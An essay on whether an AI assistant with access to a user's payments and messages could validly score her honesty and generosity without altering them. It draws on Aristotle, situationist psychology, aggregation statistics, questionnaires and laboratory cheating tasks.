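# Can an AI system measure virtue in the people it serves without corrupting it?

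## What it would mean to measure virtue

To measure virtue is to estimate how much of a moral trait, such as honesty or generosity, a person has. Teachers, employers and neighbours have always made such estimates informally, and psychologists make them with questionnaires and experiments. AI assistants could now make them too, and an assistant that handles someone's correspondence and money has access to a longer record of her conduct than any examiner or most friends have. But people who know they are being rated may start to act differently, and the rating may then corrupt the trait it is meant to measure.

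A hypothetical user, Ruth, is a self-employed bookkeeper whose assistant can read her messages, payments and calendar. She asks it how honest and generous she is. In March she noticed that a client had paid an invoice twice, told him and sent back $300. She gives $50 a month to a food bank. Her calendar lists "Mrs Alder", an elderly neighbour, two Saturdays a month. In June she wrote to a friend that she was too ill to come to dinner, and that evening she paid a restaurant bill across town.

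Ruth is invented, but her assistant is close to products on sale. OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets US subscribers link their bank accounts to the chatbot. ChatGPT can then read balances, transactions, investments and debts, and save "financial memories", such as a loan the user still owes her parents. Google (2026) let US users of its Gemini assistant connect its payments app, Google Wallet. *Google Wallet now lets Gemini analyze your spending* (Sood, 2026) describes the link as optional and read-only. Gemini could already draw on a user's emails and photos, as Fortune (2026) reported, and match confirmation emails to calendar events, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. The companies present these links as help with budgets, trips and errands, but someone could also ask the assistants about a user's character without giving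 them any new data.

### Virtue and good conduct

Ruth's refund was good conduct, but whether it was also an act of virtue depends on Ruth as well as on what she did. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* (Book II, chapter 4), Aristotle says that a person acts virtuously only if she knows what she is doing, chooses the act for its own sake, and acts from a firm and settled character.

Each condition rules out some refunds. If Ruth's accounting software had returned the money automatically, she would fail the first. If she paid because the client's auditor was bound to find the error, she would fail the second. If she did it on a whim, and would have kept the money in any other month, she would fail the third. The bank statement would be the same in all three cases. Aristotle compared this to grammar, since someone can produce a correct sentence by chance or at another person's prompting without knowing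 grammar. An AI assistant can supply that kind of prompting. If it had spotted the double payment and drafted the message to the client, the refund would still be on record as an honest act, but it would be little evidence of Ruth's own honesty.

Modern philosophers keep most of this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003) defines a virtue as an excellent and deeply rooted trait of character, a disposition to notice, feel, value and choose in certain ways as well as to act. Someone who deals honestly only because she fears exposure does not have the virtue of honesty. An honest person treats "that would be a lie" as a strong reason against saying something, though other reasons may sometimes outweigh it. Her honesty also shows in the friends she chooses and in her failure to be amused by a story about a clever swindle. Because the disposition has so many sides, the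 entry calls it reckless to credit someone with a virtue from one act, or even a series of similar acts, especially without knowing her reasons. Ruth's twelve monthly payments to a food bank, for example, may come from a standing order that she set up once and forgot.

From here on, "virtue" means a lasting disposition to act, feel and choose well for good reasons. According to Aristotle, a generous person ("liberal" in Ross's translation) gives to the right people, in the right amounts and at the right time, and does so gladly, or at least without pain. Someone who is pained by giving would rather have the money. The size of a gift alone doesn't show how generous someone is, because generosity lies in the giver's character and is relative to what the giver has. A person who gives $600 out of an income of $20,000 may well be more generous than one who gives $2,000 out of $200,000. The assistant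 can see both Ruth's gifts and her means, while her acquaintances see her gifts and can only guess at her means. But the assistant can't tell from bank data whether it pained her to give.

Everyday English uses "honesty" for both truthfulness and keeping one's agreements, but Aristotle separated them and put the second under justice. His truthful person is truthful in word and life even when nothing is at stake, and so will be all the more truthful when something is. By his division, the refund belongs mainly to justice, and the dinner excuse is better evidence about truthfulness. Data can't settle how much a white lie to a friend should weigh against $300 returned to a client, so anyone who builds an honesty score has to decide.

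But holding a measure to a standard that no human being meets would be unfair. In *Reasoning about Wrong Reasons, No Reasons, and Reasons of Virtue*, Badhwar (2014) finds two conceptions of virtue in Aristotle, a perfect one to aspire to and a realistic one that is good enough. On the realistic conception, a person who is kind in most of the important parts of her life is kind, even if she is surprisingly unkind in a few. Badhwar compares her to a skein of wool that is mostly red. This helps the case for measurement a good deal, because one can estimate how much of a skein is red from a sample of its threads, and a virtue that comes in degrees at least permits a graded score.

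People fall short of virtue in different ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes people who are honest in most situations but have blind spots, such as being disingenuous about their family origins, and people who do the right thing only after a struggle with themselves, which Aristotle's followers call continence and rank below full virtue. Others mean well but lack practical wisdom, the understanding of a situation that turns good intentions into good acts. A single number can give a person with a blind spot and a person with a daily struggle the same score, even though a friend would want to know the difference.

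### The vocabulary of measurement

A trait is a tendency that differs between people and appears across many situations and over time. Talkative people, for example, talk more than others at work, at home and on trains, this year and next. Virtues are supposed to be traits with moral worth. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Character* describes someone who tells her friends the truth but consistently lies to her parents and teachers; most people would not call her honest. Some psychologists and philosophers doubt that anyone's honesty or generosity is steady enough to count as a trait.

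An assistant can record only proxies for a trait, because nobody can record the trait itself. A proxy is something observable that stands in for the trait, as a donation does for generosity or a repaid loan for honesty. A character score is any number, rank or label, based on proxies, for how much of a moral trait someone has. This includes verbal judgments such as "You seem to be a very honest person."

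Correlation measures how closely two quantities go together across a group of people. To compute it, one takes each person's distance from the group average on both quantities, in units of the typical spread (the standard deviation), multiplies the two distances and averages the products over everyone. The result runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that there is no straight-line relation. Suppose that the share of income people give away correlates at 0.5 with how generous their friends think they are. If both quantities follow bell curves, then in two out of three randomly drawn pairs, the person who gives the larger share is also the one whose friends think them more generous, compared with one in two by chance. At a correlation of 0.3, the figure is about three in five. Even at 0.5, knowing what share one person gives narrows the range of likely opinions about that person by only 13 per cent.

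Reliability is how far repeated measurements of the same person agree. To check it, one could compute everyone's generosity score twice, once from the odd months of the year and once from the even months, and correlate the two sets. If Ruth ranks near the top in one set and near the middle in the other, and many other users' ranks shift as much, the score is unreliable. When the errors in a score are random, low reliability also limits how strongly the score can correlate with the trait. That correlation cannot exceed the square root of the reliability, so a reliability of 0.64 caps it at 0.8.

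A reliable score may not be valid. Total dollars donated per year may be a very steady figure, but it would largely track who is rich. Validity is how well a score reflects the trait it is named after, for the use someone makes of it. *The Prospects and Challenges of Measuring a Person's Overall Moral Goodness* (Sun and Schwitzgebel, 2025) gives two definitions. On the first, a test is valid if the attribute exists and differences in it cause the differences in scores. On the second, from the professional standards for educational and psychological testing, validity is how well evidence and theory support interpreting the scores in a certain way for a certain purpose. By the causal definition, a generosity score fails to the extent that it depends on income or a wish to look good. By the second definition, a score might be good enough to prompt Ruth to think about her year but nowhere near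 good enough for a bank deciding whether to lend to her.

The same paper distinguishes two kinds of measure. A fixed measure applies criteria that its designers chose in advance, such as the percentage of income given to charity. A flexible measure leaves the meaning of the trait to a judge, such as a friend who is asked how moral Ruth is. Anyone can see what a fixed measure counts, but it misses circumstances, such as a parent's need to keep a $100 windfall for a child's dental work. A flexible judge who knows the family can allow for that, but outsiders cannot easily find out what standard the judge applied. An assistant that answers Ruth's question without a formula is a flexible judge whose standard came from its training, and neither Ruth nor the developer can tell from the answer what that standard is.

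Sun and Schwitzgebel are most doubtful about measuring a person's overall moral goodness, because that requires weighing compassion, fairness and loyalty against each other on a common scale. They find the difficulties with measuring single traits, such as honesty, serious but less severe. Ruth asked about two single traits, which is the easier case.

### From act to score and back

A character score can change the person it describes when it gets back to them, whereas measuring a table leaves the table unchanged. This feedback loop has six steps.

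Ruth returns the $300, leaving a record that consists of a bank transfer and a message to the client. A model infers something about her from this record, perhaps adding "conscientious about money" to its user model, the picture of a user that an assistant builds from conversation and data. The inference becomes a score, say 82 out of 100 for honesty. Somebody then uses the score. Ruth may read it out of curiosity, or a lender, an employer or a dating service may ask for it. The next time a client overpays, Ruth acts with the score in mind, which starts the loop again.

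Something can go wrong at every step. Cash in a collecting tin leaves no record. The June restaurant bill might have been for a takeaway that Ruth ordered for her sister, in which case she was ill, as she said, and the inference that she lied is false. Better data or a better model might reduce ordinary errors like these. The last step has a different problem, because the measurement becomes one of the causes of what it measures. An accurate model does not remove this problem and may make it worse, since people have more reason to adapt to a score that others trust.

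The last step does not require a real score. Ruth only has to believe that someone will see her acts and attribute them to her, a condition that researchers call observability. If an assistant formed an estimate that nobody used and Ruth never suspected, she would have nothing to respond to. But this protects the measurement by concealing it from her, which is an awkward way to treat someone whose honesty is in question.

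### Four meanings of "corrupting"

"Corrupting" can refer to at least four different changes, and a score may bring about one of them without the rest.

The mildest form of corruption makes the measure less accurate without necessarily changing anyone's character. Suppose Ruth learns that her generosity score counts only traceable gifts, so she starts giving her loose change by bank transfer instead of putting it in a collecting tin. Her score rises, though she is no more generous than before. If only some users know this trick, differences in their scores partly reflect what they know about scoring. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the rule of thumb that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Evaluators could detect the problem by checking scores against evidence that does not feed into them, such as the opinions of people who know the users well.

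People may also shift their effort towards whatever earns points. Ruth gives up one of her Saturdays with Mrs Alder to do paid work and gives the money to the food bank. This time her conduct has changed, but it is debatable whether the change is for the worse, since the food bank may feed several families with the money. Her score has gone up, and an observer who watched only the scored acts would report an improvement, even though Mrs Alder has lost an afternoon's company.

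A person's motive can change while her conduct stays the same. Ruth gives the same sums and makes the same visits, but she now does so partly to keep her number up. Image motivation, the wish to be seen as good, has partly replaced her concern for other people. By Aristotle's second condition her acts have become less generous, though her record is unchanged. When an outside reward weakens an inner motive in this way, economists and psychologists call it crowding out. The natural test is to remove the reward and see whether giving falls below its level before the reward was introduced.

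A score could also improve people's motives. Aristotle thought that people acquire virtues by practice, and that habituation could make a spendthrift, who gives too freely and to the wrong people, generous. On this view, someone who begins to give for the sake of a score may come to care about the giving itself. A score that changes motives therefore does not necessarily corrupt them, and we need evidence to tell whether it makes them better or worse.

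The remaining possibility is that people's idea of the virtue narrows. After two years of monthly scores, Ruth comes to think that generosity is simply the share of one's income that one gives away. She may still give for the sake of generosity as she now understands it, so in that sense her motive is intact. But she no longer sees her Saturdays with Mrs Alder as generous, only as something she does at weekends. Philosophers use the term "value capture" for cases like this, where a simple published measure replaces a person's own richer values. It is hard for the person affected to detect. Early on, Ruth could have said that a score that ignored Mrs Alder was wrong. Later she would agree with the same score, so her agreement would no longer be evidence that it was right.

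## Whether people have stable traits of honesty and generosity

All of this assumes that Ruth has a particular degree of honesty that a score could measure. But she may always return overpayments, usually make up excuses to friends, and do something different on her tax return. If most people are like that, a single honesty score would not describe anything about them, however carefully a model computed it.

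### Hartshorne and May's schoolchildren

In the 1920s Hugh Hartshorne, a professor of religious education, and Mark May, a psychologist, tested whether honesty and generosity were stable traits in American schoolchildren. They ran their Character Education Inquiry from Teachers College at Columbia University with money from John D. Rockefeller (Fairchild, 2006). Some 10,865 pupils each spent about four hours on the main studies of deceit. The results came out in three volumes between 1928 and 1930.

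Hartshorne and May wanted tests that felt natural and aroused no suspicion. In one, pupils picked the meanings of 120 words. The researchers collected and copied the papers, then later returned the originals with an answer key for the children to mark themselves. Children who had changed answers to raise their scores had cheated. In another test, children tried to solve a block puzzle with their eyes shut. The chance of succeeding three times in a row without peeping was 1 in 4,096, so a child who did so had almost certainly looked. Other tests gave children chances to cheat in athletic contests, party games and homework.

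To test for stealing, the researchers gave each child a box of puzzles that also held a dime, apparently left over from another puzzle. They had numbered the boxes by seating plan, so they knew who kept the money. To test for lying, they asked the children whether they had cheated. Their test of charity is the closest to Ruth's food bank. They gave each pupil a present of a pencil case with ten articles in it, and the pupil could put any or none of them into an envelope for children who had no such things. The giving looked anonymous, but hidden marks let the researchers trace every pencil to its giver.

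Even in these controlled settings, it was sometimes hard to tell what a child had done. Hartshorne and May gave up on one method, which used two versions of an exam to catch pupils copying from their neighbours, because they could not be sure who had cheated even with the seating plan. Close supervision also made it hard to tell pupils apart. According to Time's *Cheater Children*, a news report on May's tests of 245 pupils at a Manhattan school, only 3 per cent cheated while instructors watched closely, so the other 97 per cent all looked equally honest.

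Children who cheated on one test often behaved honestly on another. Psychologists usually put the average correlation between two such tests at about 0.2. At that level, if you compare two children, the one who cheated more on the first test will also have cheated more on the second only about 56 times in 100.

Hartshorne and May concluded that neither honesty nor deceit is a unified trait. Their "doctrine of specificity" holds that a child's conduct depends mostly on the situation, on what the child has learned in similar situations, and on whether the child sees what the act implies. They pictured a boy with one vocabulary for Sunday school, another for the dinner table and a third for the alley. But Fairchild quotes them as saying of their own tests, "we do not claim to have measured deception in general".

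### The situationist argument

Forty years later the psychologist Walter Mischel made a similar case about personality as a whole. In *Personality and Assessment* (1968) he reviewed studies that compared people's trait scores with their behaviour, or their behaviour in one situation with that in another. The correlations rarely exceeded 0.3 to 0.4, and he called the idea of broad traits "untenable". This started the person-situation debate, about whether character or circumstances explain more of what people do.

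The philosophers Gilbert Harman and John Doris then used the findings to argue that most people lack traits such as compassion or honesty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016), they reasoned that if most people had such traits, systematic observation would find most people acting compassionately or honestly across a wide range of situations, but it does not. Harman suggested that there may be no such thing as character at all, while Doris allowed that a few people may be virtuous.

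In *Character and Consistency*, a chapter of his 2002 book *Lack of Character*, Doris distinguishes stable behaviour from consistent behaviour. Behaviour is stable if a person acts the same way each time a similar situation arises. It is consistent if she also acts that way in very different situations, including some that make it hard. Doris accepts that there is a good deal of stability, but denies that there is enough consistency to justify words like "honest". On his view people have local traits, so Ruth could be reliably honest about invoices and reliably dishonest about dinner invitations. A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that Doris never specifies how local these traits are. Perhaps "honest at work" is still too broad and the real trait is "honest about financial disclosure". Anyone who wanted to score local traits would have to decide how narrowly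 to define them, because traits narrow enough to fit every act would only list what a person did.

The best-known evidence in the philosophical debate concerns helping. *Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics* (Doris 1998) opens with a 1972 experiment in which Isen and Levin left a dime in the coin return of a public telephone for some callers but not others. As each caller left, a stranger dropped a folder of papers. Of the 16 people who had found a dime, 14 helped pick up the papers, but only 1 of the 25 others did. Researchers had trouble replicating this result, although other experiments on mood and helping found a similar pattern. In a 1969 experiment by Latané and Rodin, participants heard a crash and a woman's cries of pain from the next room. Of those who were alone, 70 per cent tried to help, compared with 7 per cent of those sitting with a stranger who did nothing.

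These experiments are weaker evidence against traits than they look. Each participant faced one situation once, so nobody knows whether the people who helped in one experiment would have helped in the other. A dime could make everyone more helpful without changing who was most helpful. Hartshorne and May's results are better evidence because they tested the same children repeatedly. The experiments do support a different claim that Harman and Doris stress: most people's willingness to help apparently depends on a dime or a stranger's blank face, which shouldn't sway a compassionate person.

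Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. In a 2019 study cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Philpot and colleagues watched security footage of 219 public conflicts in three countries. At least one bystander stepped in to help 91 per cent of the time, but on average fewer than 4 of about 16 bystanders did so. Such incidents also have little in common with a monthly donation, so they are better evidence about courage and compassion in emergencies than about Ruth's kind of generosity.

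Many Aristotelians reply that virtue was always supposed to be rare. That may well rescue their ethical theory, but it is less useful to someone who wants to score ordinary people, because the score would also have to describe what most of them have instead of virtue.

In 1983 the psychologists Funder and Ozer converted the results of famous experiments on situations into correlations, which came out at around 0.3 to 0.4, similar to Mischel's figures for traits. Together, these figures show that no single influence, personal or situational, predicts a single act very well, so Mischel's figures don't establish that situations are strong and traits weak.

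### What adding up acts can do

Nobody would judge a student's arithmetic from one sum. After Mischel's book, the psychologist Seymour Epstein found that people look far more consistent when researchers average their behaviour over many occasions. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the size of the improvement:

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here r is the correlation between single acts, k is the number of acts in the average, and R is the reliability of that average.

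In the formula, each act's score is partly the person's tendency and partly chance. Scores for single acts are scaled to have a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of 1. If any two acts correlate at r only because they share the tendency, the tendency accounts for r of the variance and chance for the remaining 1 − r. In a total over k acts, the tendency contributes k²r to the variance because it pushes the same way every time, while chance contributes only k(1 − r) because its effects partly cancel. R is the tendency's share of the total variance, k²r / (k²r + k(1 − r)), and dividing top and bottom by k gives the formula.

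With Hartshorne and May's correlation of 0.2, kr for five acts is 1 and the denominator is 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8, so the reliability is 0.56. For twenty acts it is 4 / 4.8, or 0.83. The square root of the reliability is the ceiling on the score's correlation with the trait, and it rises from 0.45 for one act to 0.75 for five and 0.91 for twenty. So a correlation that seemed to rule out honesty as a trait is compatible with measuring honesty quite well, given enough varied acts.

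But averaging does not make the next act predictable. Even if someone knew a child's general tendency perfectly, their predictions would correlate with the result of a single test at only about 0.45, the square root of the 0.2 correlation between tests. This matters to a lender or employer, who often cares about one act, such as whether a person will take the money this time.

The formula also assumes that the acts are interchangeable. Suppose instead that acts correlate at 0.5 within the same kind of situation and at 0.2 across different kinds. (The 0.5 is invented, but it fits Doris's view that people repeat themselves in similar circumstances.) An average of acts from one kind of situation then reflects both a person's general honesty and her habits in that kind of situation, and more data of the same kind won't separate the two.

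| Acts in the average | Correlation with general honesty | Correlation with one act in a new kind of situation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 act | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| 20 acts, all of one kind | 0.62 | 0.28 |
| 1,000 acts, all of one kind | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| 20 acts, each of a different kind | 0.91 | 0.41 |

Averaging 1,000 acts of the same kind measures honesty barely better than averaging 20, and averaging 20 varied acts measures it better than either. Yet the average of 1,000 similar acts would have a reliability of 0.999, because it would correlate almost perfectly with the average of another 1,000 acts of that kind. Anyone who checked only the reliability would think it was an excellent measure of honesty.

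### Traits as distributions, and mixed traits

If people vary this much from one act to the next, a trait may be better understood as a distribution of momentary states than as a fixed quantity that every act should express. William Fleeson and Eranda Jayawickreme proposed this view, called whole trait theory, in 2015. If we rated how truthful Ruth was in each of a hundred conversations and plotted the ratings, the plot would show that she was very truthful in many and evasive in some. A friend's plot would overlap with hers, so the friend would sometimes be the more truthful of the two. But if Ruth's average were higher than the friend's this month, it would probably be higher next month as well. The theory also explains this variation by people's goals and how they interpret a situation.

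Researchers collect such distributions by prompting people several times a day to report what they are doing and thinking. In 2009, Fleeson and Gallagher pooled studies of this kind with more than 800 participants. Questionnaire scores for broad personality traits such as extraversion correlated at 0.18 to 0.37 with single reports and at 0.38 to 0.53 with each person's average, as the argument from aggregation predicts.

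Psychologists have measured how much truthfulness varies between people and how much it varies between occasions in the same person's life. In one study, 199 people recalled up to ten occasions when they had had a particular goal, such as avoiding blame or giving someone bad news. About 90 per cent of the variation in truthfulness was between occasions in the same person's life, and about 10 per cent was between people. People were less truthful when they wanted to get out of a conversation or a chore, or to avoid blame, and more truthful when they had to give bad news. But when 181 people reported on their ordinary interactions over three weeks, about half of the variation was between people. Their scores on a truthfulness questionnaire at the start correlated at about 0.5 with their average truthfulness over the three weeks.

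The gap between 10 per cent and one half may partly reflect who chose the situations. In the first test the researchers put everybody through much the same list of awkward moments, whereas in the second people reported on their own daily lives. Some of the steadiness of everyday honesty may therefore come from steady circumstances, as Doris argued. He thinks we overestimate our friends' consistency partly because we see them on few kinds of occasion. The steadiness may also come from people arranging their lives to suit their characters, in which case their circumstances are partly evidence about them. The figures are consistent with both explanations. They are also self-reported, and someone who likes to think of herself as truthful will say so both on the questionnaire and in the daily reports.

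The philosopher Christian Miller offers another way to reconcile stable character with inconsistent conduct. He thinks most people do have traits that operate across many situations, but that these traits are neither good enough to be virtues nor bad enough to be vices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls them mixed traits because each combines morally positive and negative dispositions. Ruth, for example, might be disposed to give back what isn't hers and also to lie when the truth would embarrass her. Together these dispositions would produce a refund in March and a false excuse in June without any change in her character. The psychologists Sabini and Silver explain the bystander results similarly. They argue that people who sit still beside a passive stranger are afraid of making fools of themselves and underestimate how strong that fear is.

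Miller's and Doris's views can predict much the same behaviour, but they disagree about its cause. Doris treats Ruth's honesty with clients and her dishonesty with friends as separate habits. Miller thinks both may come from one set of dispositions, which would also affect how she acts in situations nobody has observed yet. If Miller is right, a good enough model could learn those dispositions from one part of her life and predict her conduct in another, whereas on Doris's view it would have to observe each part separately.

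Mischel himself later took a middle position. He complained in 1973 that readers had wrongly taken his book to mean that people show no consistencies, and he went on to look for patterns of the form "if this situation, then that behaviour". At a summer camp, he and his colleagues found that one child seldom became verbally aggressive when a peer teased him, while another did so more often. Such a pattern can be stable for years even though the behaviour changes from one situation to the next, so averaging a person's behaviour across situations would hide it.

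These patterns depend on how the person herself perceives a situation, which an observer working from a record may miss. Someone who hears criticism both at the office and at the bowling alley may react the same way in both, though an observer would treat them as different situations. The philosopher Rachana Kamtekar makes a related point about virtue, which is that conduct may look inconsistent from outside but make sense given a person's own values and plans.

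### Thousands of acts from one part of a life

On this evidence, people differ in honesty, and the differences persist when researchers average each person's behavior over enough occasions. The evidence on generosity is less direct because the famous helping experiments tested each person only once. Neither body of evidence justifies inferring a person's whole character from their behavior in one kind of situation.

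Ruth's assistant may have ten thousand of her acts on record, but most of them are payments and messages about bookkeeping. Many are no evidence of honesty, because almost anyone would have done the same. (In one study, people rated themselves "completely honest" in 81 per cent of the episodes of a day.) In *Character and Consistency*, Doris calls a situation diagnostic if it is unfavourable enough to good behaviour that behaving well is evidence about the person. A direct debit that pays a supplier on time isn't diagnostic, but a double payment that the client hasn't noticed is. There may be only two or three of those in a year, so the useful sample is much smaller than the record.

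The assistant should count the kinds of situation it has seen as well as the acts, and limit its claims to those situations. The record supports "You returned all three overpayments that I can see", which describes a local trait, but "You are an honest person" also covers how Ruth treats her friends, her sister and the tax office. A developer could test how well honesty in one area predicts honesty in another by scoring many users separately on money, promises and what they tell their friends, and correlating the scores. High correlations would support a general honesty score, while correlations near 0.2 would be a reason to keep the scores separate. But to run that test, or to improve the score afterwards, the developer would need records from more parts of people's lives, which means monitoring Ruth in more places.

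## Questionnaires, acquaintances and laboratory tests of character

Suppose Ruth's assistant scores her 82 out of 100 for honesty. To check that score, its developer needs other evidence of how honest she is, and to train a model to produce such scores, it needs similar evidence about thousands of people. No definitive measure of honesty exists, but the developer can ask users about themselves, ask people who know them, or give them a chance to cheat and see what they do. Psychologists have long used all three methods. A model that learns to reproduce the results of one will also reproduce its mistakes.

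### Asking the person

The psychologists Christopher Peterson and Martin Seligman created the VIA Inventory of Strengths to go with their 2004 handbook of virtues. Respondents rate 96 statements on a five-point scale from "very much unlike me" to "very much like me". They receive a ranking of 24 character strengths, including honesty and kindness, and the top four to seven count as their "signature strengths". The ranking compares a person's strengths with one another, so honesty could come first on someone's list even if they are less honest than a neighbour whose list puts it ninth. This is fine for helping people build on what they do well, but the ranks are of little use for checking a score that compares people.

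The HEXACO questionnaire compares people on six broad traits, and they can fill it in about themselves or about someone they know (Lee and Ashton, 2016, *Psychometric Properties of the HEXACO-100*). The most relevant trait here is Honesty-Humility. *The correlation of honesty-humility and learning goals with academic cheating* defines its four parts as sincerity (being genuine with other people), fairness (avoiding fraud and corruption), greed avoidance (having little interest in wealth and status) and modesty. In one item, respondents say whether they would steal a million dollars if they knew they could never get caught. A bank record can't show this, but the item works only if people who would steal the money admit it.

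Honesty-Humility also covers more than honesty, so a truthful person who loves expensive watches scores lower than one who doesn't. In *Agreement on the perception of moral character*, Helzer, Furr and colleagues wanted traits that were uncontroversially moral, so they wrote their own 41-item Moral Character Questionnaire, with items such as "Tells the truth". In 2022, Furr and colleagues published another questionnaire of the same name, which gives separate scores for honesty, compassion, fairness, loyalty, respect and purity, and one for moral character as a whole.

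On scales like these, a higher score always counts as better, whereas Aristotle thought a person could have too much of a good tendency. McManus (2022), in *An Empirically Grounded Theory of Conscientiousness as an Aristotelian Virtue*, found no validated measure of any virtue in Aristotle's sense and tried to build one for conscientiousness, with questions about motives, emotions, practical wisdom and excess. In samples of 301 people and 130 students, the answers split into a virtuous part and an excessive part. Higher virtuous scores tended to go with greater life satisfaction, and higher excessive scores with more depression, anxiety and stress. These preliminary findings suggest that a single "more is better" scale can fail to distinguish virtuous conscientiousness from excess.

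The best-documented failure of self-report is that people tend to describe themselves more favourably when something depends on their answers. Anglim and colleagues (2017), whose study Sun and Schwitzgebel describe, compared people who took the HEXACO as part of a job application with people who took it for research. The applicants scored higher by 0.50 standard deviations on sincerity and 0.86 on fairness. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, the average applicant scored higher than 69 per cent of the research group on sincerity and 81 per cent on fairness. Some of the gap could be real, since these were different people, but the applicants are unlikely to have been that much fairer. If all applicants inflated their scores equally, an employer could still rank them correctly. More likely, some inflate a lot and others not at all, in which case the test penalises those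 who answer honestly.

More moral people may even rate themselves lower than less moral people do. Sun and Schwitzgebel call this "rating inversion" and offer several reasons to expect some cases of it. A person who understands how sexism works may see traces of it in herself, while a more sexist person who has never thought about it sees none. Honest people may hold themselves to stricter standards, which is a form of reference bias, and humble people are unlikely to praise their own humility.

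Their main evidence is a 2014 study by Sedikides and colleagues, in which prisoners rated themselves above the average member of the community for being moral, kind, honest, trustworthy and dependable. Obeying the law was the only good quality in the study for which they did not. This shows how little a flattering self-rating may mean, but it does not demonstrate an inversion, because the prisoners were comparing themselves with an imagined average person. An inversion would mean that less honest people give themselves higher scores than more honest people give themselves.

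### Asking people who know her

An acquaintance has less reason to flatter Ruth than Ruth does, but also sees less of her. To test how closely the two views match, Helzer and colleagues had 173 students and local residents rate themselves on the 41 items, and had 493 of their friends, relatives and coworkers rate them too. The table gives the correlations between self-ratings and one acquaintance's ratings, and between two acquaintances' ratings of the same person.

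| Trait | Self and one acquaintance | Two acquaintances |
|---|---|---|
| Overall moral character | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Temperance (self-control) | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Fairness | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Honesty | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Compassion | 0.15 | 0.22 |

Helzer and colleagues take the agreement as evidence that moral character exists, since something in the person must be leading different judges to the same view. They checked whether the agreement came merely from friends liking the person, and found that accounting for liking made almost no difference. Their argument is a good one for overall character, but there is little agreement about honesty to explain, because the correlation is only 0.09. If one acquaintance thinks Ruth is more honest than another user, and a second acquaintance of each then rates them, the second pair of ratings will put Ruth ahead only about 53 times in 100.

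Part of the problem is noise in the questionnaire. The self-rated honesty items had a reliability of only 0.52, and correcting for unreliability in both the self-ratings and the acquaintances' ratings would raise the agreement between them from 0.20 to about 0.32. A developer could also average ratings from more acquaintances. By the Spearman-Brown formula, a reliability of 0.8 would require about 13 acquaintances for overall character, but about 40 for honesty. Few people have 40 acquaintances who know them well enough to judge, and the median number in this study was two.

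Acquaintances judge honesty badly, and asking more of them might not help. As Sun and Schwitzgebel point out, to catch someone being dishonest you have to know the truth and also know that she has misrepresented it. A lack of compassion is harder to hide. Ruth's friend believed she was too ill for dinner in June, and so has no reason to rate her honesty lower. A skilled liar may therefore get excellent references from the people she lies to, while someone who admits her lies gives her friends reasons to think less of her. As a result, the less honest person can get the higher rating here too.

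Other studies report better agreement. Moshagen and colleagues, in *Meta-analytic investigations of the HEXACO personality inventory*, pooled many samples and found that people's ratings of their own HEXACO traits agreed closely with observers' ratings. But Helzer and colleagues note that earlier work on Honesty-Humility found much lower agreement about sincerity than about fairness, greed avoidance and modesty. Sincerity is the part of the trait closest to truthfulness, and it is harder for friends to see than a taste for luxury. Cohen, Panter and colleagues (2013), in *Agreement and Similarity in Self-Other Perceptions of Moral Character*, surveyed pairs of people who knew each other well. They judged each other's moral character with reasonable accuracy, but also tended to assume the other person was much like themselves.

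Acquaintances don't clearly rate people less generously than people rate themselves. People usually nominate informants who think well of them, and in Helzer and colleagues' study the informants' average ratings were higher than the self-ratings on most traits, including honesty. *Self–Other Agreement in Personality Reports*, a meta-analysis covering 33,033 people, found almost no average difference between self-ratings and informant ratings, but it looked at the Big Five, a set of broad traits such as extraversion that carry less moral weight. Sun and Schwitzgebel conclude that the ideal informant knows you well and doesn't particularly like you. Such informants are hard to find because people who know you well usually like you.

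### Dice, coins and gifts

Laboratory tests observe what people do, so they don't depend on what people are willing to report about themselves. In a typical die-roll task, a participant rolls a die in private and earns €5 for reporting a certain number. The researchers can't tell whether she lied, but they know how often the number should come up, so they can estimate how many people in a group were prepared to lie.

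Let p be the chance of really winning and d the share of people who would report a win whatever they rolled. Everyone in that share reports a win, and so does a fraction p of the rest. The total share of reported wins is

P = d + (1 − d)p

which rearranges to d = (P − p) / (1 − p). Suppose that the chance of winning is one in four and 445 people out of 1,000 report a win. Then d is 0.195 / 0.75, or 26 per cent. About 250 of the 445 really won and 195 lied, so a person who reports a win is more likely to be telling the truth than not. The only people whose individual honesty is clear are the 555 who reported a loss and gave up the money.

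The 26 per cent is a real estimate. *Who lies?* (Heck, Thielmann and colleagues, 2018) reanalysed 16 studies of this kind with 4,855 participants, who had also filled in the Honesty-Humility questionnaire. People who described themselves as more honest and humble cheated less. With each standard deviation increase in score, the odds of being prepared to lie fell by almost half (an odds ratio of 0.53). An estimated 38.1 per cent of people one standard deviation below the average score were prepared to lie, compared with 14.8 per cent of those one standard deviation above it. No other broad personality trait improved the prediction. *Filling in the missing pieces* (Hilbig, Thielmann and Heck, 2025) later confirmed the link in 1,916 people, using two paid tests of dishonesty.

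When Heck and colleagues separated the four parts of the trait, modesty predicted honest reporting about as well as fairness did. This suggests that the questionnaire's items about cheating are not the only reason it predicts cheating. They also checked whether people were just trying to be consistent with answers they had recently given. The link was no weaker in the half of the studies where at least two weeks passed between the questionnaire and the task.

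This is good evidence that self-reports contain information about honesty, and it counts against wholesale rating inversion. It is much less useful for judging one person. Of every 100 people who score one standard deviation below average, about 62 would have told the truth about the die, so an employer who treated them all as cheats would be wrong about most of them. Even at two standard deviations below average, a level only about one person in 44 scores below, an estimated 53.6 per cent would have told the truth. These participants also had nothing to gain from a high questionnaire score, so the link may not be as strong among job applicants.

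Researchers learn more about each person from more rolls. In *Beyond attention*, an experiment on whether the stimulant methylphenidate affects honesty, participants made 25 rolls with an even chance of winning each time. An honest person would report 20 or more wins only about once in 490 sessions, so that result would be strong evidence of cheating. But honest people get 15 or more wins about one time in five, so researchers can't reliably tell someone who cheats a little from someone who is honest and lucky. The drug reduced dishonesty, so a person's result depends partly on her state that day as well as on her character.

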